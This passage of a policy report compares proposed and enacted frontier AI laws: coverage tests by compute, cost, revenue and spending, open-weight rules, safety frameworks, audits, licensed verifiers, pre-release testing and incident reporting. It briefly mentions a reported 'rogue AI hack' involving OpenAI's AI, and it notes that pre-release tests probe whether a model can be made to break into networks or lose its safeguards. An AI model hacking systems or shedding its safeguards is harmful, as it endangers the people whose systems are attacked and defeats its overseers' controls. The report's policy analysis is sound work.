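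A law can also cover a company without covering every incident involving its AI. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's AI. By Epoch's count, OpenAI had already trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the gap was probably in the law's other definitions, not its compute threshold.

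### Training cost and company revenue

A cost test can keep a compute threshold from covering ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost at least $100 million. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so the model is covered. At $1 an hour, the same run costs $69 million and the model is not covered.

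Exempting cheap models is useful if they are safe, but it also exempts developers who learn to train dangerous models cheaply. CSIS gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million, although the experiments that led to it seem to have cost much more. Michigan's House Bill 4668 addresses this by counting spending across a developer's whole program. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on one model. A company can still dispute the total, especially if it owns its chips or buys computing from a partner at a discount, so a bill should value compute at market prices.

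Revenue is easier to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. A revenue threshold also protects start-ups well. But a laboratory can train a very dangerous model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, a new company with $5 billion from investors and no product would have only the lighter duties. The same would be true of a company whose sales rose from $200 million to $2 billion this year, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

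SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, which stops a large company from avoiding coverage by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. This rule doesn't reach independent laboratories funded by investment. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, uses a broader set of size tests, including more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI development and more than $500 million in annual research spending. Either of these two tests would cover a laboratory with no product.

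### Measured capability and designation

The other tests are proxies for capability, so it seems natural to measure capability directly. A bill could cover any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, whatever the model's size or cost. This would catch a small specialized model that every other test misses.

Basing coverage on a capability requires someone to find the capability first. If finding it brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public relies on developers for most of its information about dangerous models. Capabilities also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organization METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' ability to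 do AI research is becoming harder to measure.

One possible way around this is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use it to set voluntary limits on their progress. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A law based on loss would give developers a reason to shift more work to that stage.

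A capability test therefore works better alongside a size test than on its own. The ballot initiative requires companies to meet both tests. Under a similar California proposal that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed, a new state commission would define the capability threshold, so the law would not have to set one in advance. Requiring both still leaves out a small developer with a dangerous model, and covered developers can dispute the test results.

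Designation lets an official add a model or company that the numerical tests have missed. An early draft of SB 53 had a weak version, which would have required California's attorney general to report to the Legislature after deciding that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have taken a new law. The EU's AI Office can designate directly, which is faster but gives companies less warning.

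Officials can designate only the developers and models they know about, and a developer with no duty to register could finish a model before the authority heard of it. The power to designate also makes investment less predictable if any company might come under the law at any time. A bill can reduce both problems by requiring a short confidential notice from developers above a fairly low threshold, such as 10^25 operations of training compute, and by listing the evidence that justifies a designation. Developers should have a right to appeal, but urgent duties should continue until a court decides.

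### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by applying the law to companies with large AI research budgets. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

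AI developers resemble banks more than drug companies in how the risks of their products can change. A drug company can test a drug before selling it, and the drug seldom becomes more dangerous afterward because of something the company does. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators watch the bank. An AI developer can change a model after release, connect it to new tools or give it more time to reason, and each change may affect what the model can do.

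A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1 models, first released in September 2024, worked through problems at length before answering and performed better when given more time. A training threshold doesn't count the compute this uses. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly used far less than 10^26 operations in training, yet it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A company can also run dozens of small models together as one system. A law that covers the company includes all of these models and systems.

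A company-based law also removes the need to define a new model. Developers constantly modify, combine and retrain existing models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Under a company-based law, a developer could report every few months on any major new capabilities it has found, with an extra report before an especially risky decision. This seems an advantage over SB 53. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case, since Anthropic almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on research, so all its models would be covered regardless of training compute.

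Companies might try to evade the spending test by dividing research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. Their argument is probably right for American companies, but it is less convincing for a private foreign developer whose accounts the authority can't inspect.

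A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules, which is true but leaves smaller developers uncovered. The spending test could also be too broad, because a large technology company may spend $1 billion on general-purpose AI without building anything near the frontier.

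A test that combines spending and computing power avoids some of these errors. SB 27, which a California senator introduced on December 8, 2026, would limit how much computing power the largest developers can use for frontier AI research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. The spending test excludes start-ups, and the compute test excludes large companies that have never trained a substantial model. The compute threshold can be low because the spending test already protects start-ups. The combined test would still miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model, so the bill would need a designation power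 to cover it.

### How thresholds become outdated

Training compute once tracked capability reasonably well, because developers mostly improved their models by making them larger. A compute threshold written into law becomes a less reliable guide to capability as developers find other ways to improve their models and some choose designs that stay below the threshold.

A compute threshold can become too low for some developers and too high for others. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so the law begins to cover ordinary businesses whose models are well behind the frontier. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warns of this kind of expansion. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which Epoch AI's *capabilities index*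 calls an increase in software efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about two years. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary businesses but miss more of the efficient models, while lowering it would do the opposite. This is another reason to combine compute with spending or designation.

The dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill shows that choosing a compute threshold depends heavily on accurate figures for how much compute models use. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*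 (2026) reports that he added on November 30 that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the threshold. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, contradict this for most Claude models, which are less than ten times above the threshold, if they exceed it at all.

Sacks's concern about start-ups is better founded than his comparison. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A threshold that low is reasonable if it triggers only a confidential notice or is combined with a spending test. If it alone triggered heavy duties, they would fall on companies that the bill's drafters probably don't have in mind.

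One way legislators can keep the threshold current is to amend it themselves, as under SB 53. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The Legislature then decides whether to act. This keeps an important decision with elected representatives, but a threshold could be wrong for a year or more before they change it. For the first review, the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments only until June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. The department can still consider his figures, since the statute requires it to assess recent evidence.

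An agency can update a definition by regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute. California's *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update its definition every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Another draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer through rulemaking, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis. But an agency might extend the law to companies that legislators never meant to cover.

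A sensible compromise is to let the agency move the threshold within limits set by statute. A British bill might provide: "The Secretary of State may by regulations set the compute threshold at any value between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, after publishing the evidence for the change and giving six months' notice." Designation would cover urgent cases before a change took effect, and a threshold outside the range would need a new act. Companies could then plan for a known range of thresholds.

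California may soon go further. In November 2026, its government recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it had already found that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. But a standard for every AI company gives up the main advantage of a frontier bill, which is that most businesses can ignore it. If legislators adopt the recommendation, they should keep the baseline very light and reserve expensive testing for companies that meet the criteria above.

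### Open-weight models

Open-weight models need separate treatment because the developer can't correct a mistake after release. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. But these models are cheap, private and easy to adapt, and they give businesses an alternative to a few large suppliers.

The politics are difficult for similar reasons. In July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration might ban or limit open-weight models, Nvidia organized an open letter defending them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, writes that most of the AI industry supported the letter, and that OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It says it opposes a ban, but Masnick argues that the restrictions it favors would remove most of what makes these models useful.

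The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Exempting open-weight models completely would be the simplest policy and would place no burden on their users, but it would be much harder to justify. It would apply the lightest rules to the releases that are hardest to reverse, and a developer could escape its duties by publishing the weights.

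The opposite choice is to impose stricter duties before release. An evaluator would test the model as a criminal might use it, with its safeguards removed and with extra training on dangerous material. Waiting is most valuable at this stage because, if the tests found a dangerous capability, the developer could still remove it or keep the weights private.

The break-even method from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the cost. Assuming open-weight models account for 10% of AI use in Britain, a 30-day lag on that share would cost about £0.3 billion a year on the high OECD estimate. To break even, the rule would have to lower the yearly probability of a £100 billion harm by 0.3 percentage points. That is plausible for the most capable models, but not for small ones that add little to what anyone can already download. The duty should therefore apply only to models that meet the bill's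 coverage test or go well beyond the open-weight models already available. It would do little if foreign developers ignored it, so it also depends on enforcement abroad.

The free evaluations and certification proposed in the Oxford Martin report are meant to attract developers instead of compelling them. A developer would give the government's testing institute its model before release. The institute would run a published set of tests within a fixed period and send back the results. If the model passed, the developer could advertise a certificate naming the exact version and the dangers tested. Business customers might prefer a certified model, and the government would learn about new models early. If each evaluation cost £2 million and the institute did 20 a year, the program would cost £40 million, half the £80 million compliance bill in the earlier example.

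The most careless developers are the least likely to volunteer for free testing, and a certificate stops being informative once someone modifies the model. Free voluntary testing is therefore a good policy for models below the threshold, where a mandatory test would cost too much for the risk involved. Testing before release should be compulsory for models above the threshold, though the government could still pay for it so that the rule doesn't favor wealthy companies.

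### Start-ups that build on these models

Most start-ups never train a large model. They adapt an existing one, often with open weights, to a task such as reading medical records. If the original developer were exempt, start-ups would keep quick and cheap access to every model, but would have to investigate its dangers themselves or ignore them. Stricter duties on the developer would cause some delays, and might lead start-ups to use older models or untested foreign ones. Free evaluations would give start-ups test results that they could not afford to produce themselves and could show to cautious customers.

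For start-ups, the definition of training compute may matter even more. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^22 to adapt it. If the total counts, the start-up becomes a frontier developer by adding less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Its low revenue would spare it the heavier duties, but it might still have to publish a transparency report about a model it barely changed.

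SB 1047 avoided this by giving fine-tuned models their own threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The EU places only light transparency duties on companies that fine-tune models. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate rule for distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, but legislators removed it. CSIS thinks they probably realized that developers could produce small, powerful models by other methods.

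A drafter can protect start-ups with one sentence: "A company's training compute does not include compute used by an unaffiliated company to train a model that it later modifies." The word "unaffiliated" prevents a large developer from training a model in one subsidiary and finishing it in another to avoid coverage. The exclusion should end if the start-up deliberately adds a dangerous capability, such as expertise in making viruses more transmissible, because even a little extra training could then create a serious risk that the original developer never tested for.

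## Duties on developers and outside checks

Once drafters have chosen which developers to cover, they have to decide what those developers must do and who will check that they do it. The duties can range from publishing a safety framework to handing over a model for testing before its release. Heavier duties can catch problems that lighter ones miss, but they usually cost more, take longer and let more outsiders see a developer's secrets.

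| Duty | Problem it can catch | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No plan for severe risks | Staff time, some disclosure of methods | California, New York |
| Follow the framework | A plan that the company ignores | Less freedom to change course | California, New York |
| Compliance audit | Hidden or unnoticed breaches of the plan | Fees, outside access to internal records | Illinois, from 2028 |
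| Adequacy audit | A plan that is too weak for the risk | A standing team of specialists with deep access | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act |
| Pre-release testing | A dangerous ability or weak safeguard in one model | Possible delay, access to an unreleased model | Voluntary US agreements |

### Publishing a framework and following it

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including the security of unreleased model weights, the risks of internal use, and the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and explains how it applies them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

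New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same list. The New York State Senate text is slightly stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay for it. Both states receive summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and keep them confidential. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made those assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's late amendments.

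Disclosure costs developers little, and it lets researchers, customers and rival companies compare what developers do. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A disclosure law would at least require any of the other four companies it covered to explain how they assess those dangers.

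Disclosure is less useful because developers in both states may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security if released. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted text for five years, but the disclosure rules don't require them to send it to the state, so regulators may see only what the public sees.

A published plan reduces risk only if the company follows it, so both laws penalize developers that break their own frameworks. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the late amendments. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.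 These sums are small for the companies involved, since even a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for these duties, takes in $1 million in less than a day.

A developer can also avoid breaking its framework by weakening it first. Both states allow this if the developer publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety promises, or finding ways around them, in the past two years. The laws make such retreats visible but don't prevent them. They may also encourage vague frameworks, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "test appropriately" than a promise to run a named test before every release.

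Two changes would help with little added burden. The bill could set minimum contents for each framework, including named tests and the results that trigger a safeguard. It could also require developers to publish any change that weakens a safeguard, with reasons, 30 days before it takes effect, so that researchers and officials have time to object.

It is too early to judge how well any of these penalties work. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither state has yet been able to fine a developer under them. California's law has applied for less than a year, and the EU has only had the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

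### The compliance audit in Illinois

Illinois added a requirement for independent audits to check whether frontier developers keep their promises. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. They start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

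The developer hires an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, the auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

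Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for biological weapons knowledge before release. An auditor could compare the test logs with the release date and discover that the company launched a model two days before the results came in. Nobody could learn this from the company's website. An employee might report it, but a law that relies on employees works only if someone takes the risk of reporting each time.

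The Illinois audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act, but the text limits it to the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, and the incident duty is in a different section. Other bills should require the auditor to check the incident log as well, because a company that hides an accident is unlikely to mention it in its framework.

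Secrecy could also weaken the audit. A developer may forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes, and require them to work on its premises. Some of these limits are sensible, since a stolen file could help an attacker, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a critical finding later. The Illinois authorities have a right only to the redacted report, even on request. A better rule would give officials the full report under strict security and require the auditor to list every restriction that affected its work.

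Audit fees are probably modest. If an audit takes ten specialists three months, at £200,000 a year each, it costs £0.5 million. Auditing eight developers would cost £4 million a year. By the break-even method used earlier, the audits would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly probability of a £100 billion harm by 0.004 percentage points. They also wouldn't delay releases, because a developer can release a model before the report is finished.

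### Why California and New York dropped the audit

Two states removed the audit requirement from their bills, which is surprising given its low cost. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 had no audit requirement at first, gained one in July 2025 and lost it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. CSIS links the removals to industry pressure. Both final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

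The audit was one of several concessions. California also cut its top penalty and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped whistleblower protections and lowered its fines. Both states ended up with a disclosure law that the largest companies could mostly satisfy with their existing practices.

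Legislating later probably helped Illinois, because developers already faced nearly identical rules in two states and the audit was the main new burden. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that OpenAI had endorsed the states' shared approach as the foundation for a de facto national standard. An earlier Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, had also contained a yearly audit. Concern about dangerous models had grown since Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. The audit was also fairly easy to accept because it checks only compliance, allows strict secrecy and doesn't start until 2028.

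Michigan's House Bill 4668 also includes mandatory outside checks, but CSIS warns that legislators could still remove them.

### The EU Code of Practice

A company with a poor framework can still get a perfect result in a compliance audit. Judging whether its safeguards are good enough requires examining the model and the framework's content. The EU has taken steps toward requiring this, although the AI Act itself lets developers of the most capable models choose between internal and outside evaluation.

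The voluntary Code of Practice has the stricter rule. CSIS reports that companies that sign it must use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find adequate experts.

Industry groups objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework." The exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating an expensive evaluation for a minor update would waste scarce experts' time, and companies can't comply with a requirement to hire experts if none are available.

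But both exceptions could be too easy to use. A new model may resemble an old one on standard tests and still be much better at a dangerous task that those tests leave out. A developer that would rather avoid outside evaluation has little reason to search hard for an evaluator. A bill that copies these exceptions should require the developer to publish the evidence that its model is similar to an older one, and let a government institute do the evaluation if no private expert is available.

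### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate compliance from adequacy. The bill sets three levels of duty, and companies on the higher levels must also meet the requirements of the lower ones. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Every developer of a model above the bill's compute threshold must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a framework. It needs a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, from a competent auditor, licensed or not. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period,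 must also hire a licensed independent verification organization, or verifier, to judge whether its framework, management and safeguards are adequate.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the two checks to marking an essay, where judging the argument takes much more work than seeing whether the student answered the question. He thinks the heavier check should apply to a company that exceeds either the revenue or the spending threshold.

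A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and have 180 days to write the rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. A license applicant must submit a plan explaining its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would have developers correct problems and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary may approve the plan only after finding it adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

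A very large developer then chooses one of the licensed verifiers and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models used only inside the company. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is enough. If new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days.

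The simultaneous report is a valuable safeguard because the developer can't see a private draft of the final report and persuade the verifier to soften a finding. The penalties are also much stronger than the states'. A violation can cost $1 million for each day it continues, or about $30 million for a month.

Some important parts of the scheme are weaker. The bill requires a developer to describe its response to a recommendation, but leaves it to the Under Secretary's rules to specify when corrective action is mandatory. The duty to hire a verifier begins no earlier than a year after the first suitable one gets a license, and never begins if no suitable organization applies. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill provides little for the office that must do this work. The fees the office collects from developers cover the cost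 of registering them, but there is no similar provision for licensing verifiers.

The standard of adequacy is another problem, because a verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes even if a $10 million safeguard would halve the danger. A drafter should also require the developer to have adopted every further safeguard whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes.

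### Government examiners or private verifiers

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a different plan. Government examiners would at first do all the verification, checking compliance and adequacy for every covered developer, because no healthy market for private verification exists. A permanent team would watch each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks.

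Private verifiers could join later, one area of risk at a time, after an official certified that enough of them were ready. In the second phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine compliance. In the third, two private verifiers would usually examine compliance, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. The government would still do some of the examinations, and it would always judge adequacy itself.

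| Question | FRONTIER Act | ARI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges adequacy? | A licensed private verifier, for very large developers | The government, for all covered developers |
| Who checks compliance? | A private auditor | The government at first, later with private verifiers |
| Who chooses the private checker? | The developer | The developer chooses one; in the last phase, the government assigns another |
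| How do fees reach the verifier? | The developer hires it | Through a fund run by the regulator |
| Can victims sue the verifier? | Only for willful misconduct causing death or serious injury | Protection is limited and shrinks as the verifier's role grows |

ARI is right that adequacy is partly a political judgment. Technical specialists can estimate catastrophic risk, but an accountable official, rather than a private company, should decide how much of it the public should accept in return for economic benefits.

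Finding enough examiners would be difficult. ARI's plan covers five areas of risk, so two examinations in each would mean up to ten per developer, or up to 80 per cycle for eight developers. ARI admits that the government, which would compete with AI companies for specialists, probably couldn't sustain that volume alone. The FRONTIER Act makes better use of private experts, but its adequacy checks can't begin until those experts have formed suitable organizations.

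A bill could combine ARI's starting point with much of the FRONTIER Act's reporting procedure. Government examiners would begin with the few largest developers, and licensed private auditors would check compliance at the others. As private verifiers improved, they could supply technical findings on adequacy, while the regulator kept the final decision. This approach would probably start faster than a private market but expand more slowly. It would work only if the legislature funded the examiners properly. The discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. King considers CAISI worth supporting regardless of who does the licensing.

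### Testing before release

Framework audits can miss a danger in a particular model, especially if the company built it after the auditors' last visit. Pre-release testing examines the model itself. Testers might try to obtain instructions for a biological weapon, get the model to break into a computer network, or remove its safeguards. The developer can then fix the problems found before customers, including any criminals among them, have access.

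This is the most expensive duty because it can delay a release. Under the high OECD estimate for Britain, a constant two-week lag affecting 7% of AI use would cost about £0.1 billion a year. To break even, the tests would have to lower the yearly probability of a £100 billion harm by about 0.1 percentage points. If the lag affected all AI use, it would cost £1.5 billion a year, and the tests would have to lower that probability by 1.5 percentage points.

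Much of the delay is avoidable. Developers run their own tests for weeks before a release, and outside testers could work on a nearly finished version at the same time. The law should set a deadline for the testers and require another test only if the developer makes a change that could affect the results. It should also require a test before a model does extensive work inside the company.

Testing creates a security risk because more people learn how the model works and where its safeguards fail. Testers should therefore use the developer's secure systems instead of taking a copy of the weights, and the public report should leave out instructions that would help an attacker.

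The United States already has some pre-release testing by agreement. CSIS reports that by June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had said the administration was considering a process to prove future models safe before release, but the executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access.

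The government's other actions that month were less voluntary. ARI writes that the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. So companies risk delays even without a testing law, and they can't read the criteria in advance. A statute with published tests and deadlines could be easier to plan for than these informal requests.

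### What a statute would add to voluntary checks

Voluntary commitments expanded on September 29, 2026, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may have no common standard to apply for the first few weeks.

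Some evaluators already work inside the companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

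This kind of access may be more useful than a yearly audit because someone who works beside the developers can notice a hurried decision or a missing test in time to act. The agreements also let everyone learn which methods work before a legislature requires them.

But a company can change or end a voluntary agreement, and may be most tempted to do so when the evaluators find something embarrassing. Coverage also varies between companies. Microsoft had a testing agreement in June but isn't one of the six companies in the Accord, while Meta is in the Accord but was not on CSIS's list of testing agreements. A statute could require every covered developer to give evaluators the same minimum access, protect evaluators from dismissal for a critical report, and require urgent findings to be sent to an official. It could also prevent a careless company from gaining an advantage by refusing to take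 part. Existing embedded evaluators who meet the same conditions should count toward the law's requirements, so that companies don't pay twice for the same check.

### Auditing when the science is immature

Critics could reasonably argue that audits would certify developers' paperwork without showing that their models are safe. No established method exists for measuring the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe, and a signed report may make a guess look scientific. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but those for frontier models are still developing.

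Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that the bill doesn't write today's methods into law. Fathom, an organization that welcomed the bill, points out that competing verifiers could improve their tests and that the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work failed. The bill also requires revocation when new technology makes a verifier's methods obsolete. This flexibility is useful, but it doesn't help a verifier make a difficult judgment today. Suppose a model brings $1 billion in yearly benefits and could cause a $100 billion disaster. A verifier that estimates the yearly probability of disaster at 0.5% would approve the model because the expected loss is $0.5 billion, while one that estimates 2% would reject it because the expected loss is $2 billion.

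Learning from failures would also be slow. If poor safeguards leave a 2% yearly chance of disaster, there is an 82% chance of no disaster in ten years, and a bad verifier could keep a good reputation all that time. Regulators need other ways to find weak work, such as having a second team repeat some of the tests without seeing the first team's results. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment for this purpose, and ARI would investigate any marked difference between two examinations.

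The objection is much weaker for compliance audits. An auditor doesn't need a complete science of AI risk to find out whether a company ran a promised test, restricted access to its weights or gave its safety staff the authority it described. A bill can make these audits compulsory now. Adequacy reports should start with a list of specific weaknesses and the evidence for them, and give any probability as a range, because a pass or fail would hide how uncertain the judgment is.

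### Auditors that developers choose and pay

Even a capable auditor may be lenient if it could lose a client over a critical report, whether or not the client makes an explicit threat. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act forbid developers from tying an auditor's payment to the result, but a developer unhappy with its audit can still hire a different auditor the next year.

King expects competition to help, because verifiers will want a good reputation and developers won't want a slow or incompetent verifier. But a developer may value speed, low fees and a report with few criticisms more than a thorough search for problems. The threat of losing a license gives verifiers a reason to be thorough, though only if the regulator has enough staff to recognize bad work.

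The FRONTIER Act weakens another incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations would accept the work without some protection, since one mistake could leave them liable for a $100 billion disaster. ARI accepts limited protection while the government does the main examination, but opposes immunity for negligence once the public depends on private verifiers. A cap on damages would be a better compromise than near-total immunity, because verifiers could buy insurance and both they and their insurers would still have a reason to be careful.

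ARI's other safeguards address the choice of auditor more directly. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and staff would face limits on moving between verifiers and the companies they examine. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer, which is difficult in such a small industry. If eight developers each hired one verifier for similar fees, a 25% cap would require every verifier to have at least four clients, leaving room for only two verifiers. A strict cap could therefore reduce the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' work.

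A simpler option is for the regulator to keep a list of licensed auditors, assign one to each developer for three years, and pay the auditor from fees collected in advance. A developer could object to an auditor because of a conflict of interest or a security problem, but not because the auditor had written a critical report. This would cost little more than letting developers choose, and auditors would no longer need to please the developer to keep the job. The regulator could still make poor assignments or favor auditors that avoid controversy, so a second auditor should repeat a sample of the work each year.

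## Incident reporting and information-sharing

Audits and pre-release tests won't catch every dangerous behavior, and some will appear only once a model is in use. When one does, an authority needs to know quickly, as do other companies whose safeguards might fail in the same way. Information about an incident can travel by four routes, and existing laws treat each differently.

| Route | What is shared | Duty and speed |
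|---|---|---|
| Developer to government | Incidents that meet a legal definition | Mandatory in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, within 24 hours to 15 days |
| Employee to government | Dangers or violations that the employer may be hiding | Voluntary, with no deadline; protection from retaliation varies |
| Company to company | Attack methods, software flaws, failed safeguards | Mostly voluntary; a US law of 2015 protects the sharing of cyber threats |
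| Government to government | Reports already received | Mostly optional, with limits on which governments may receive them |

### Which incidents a developer must report

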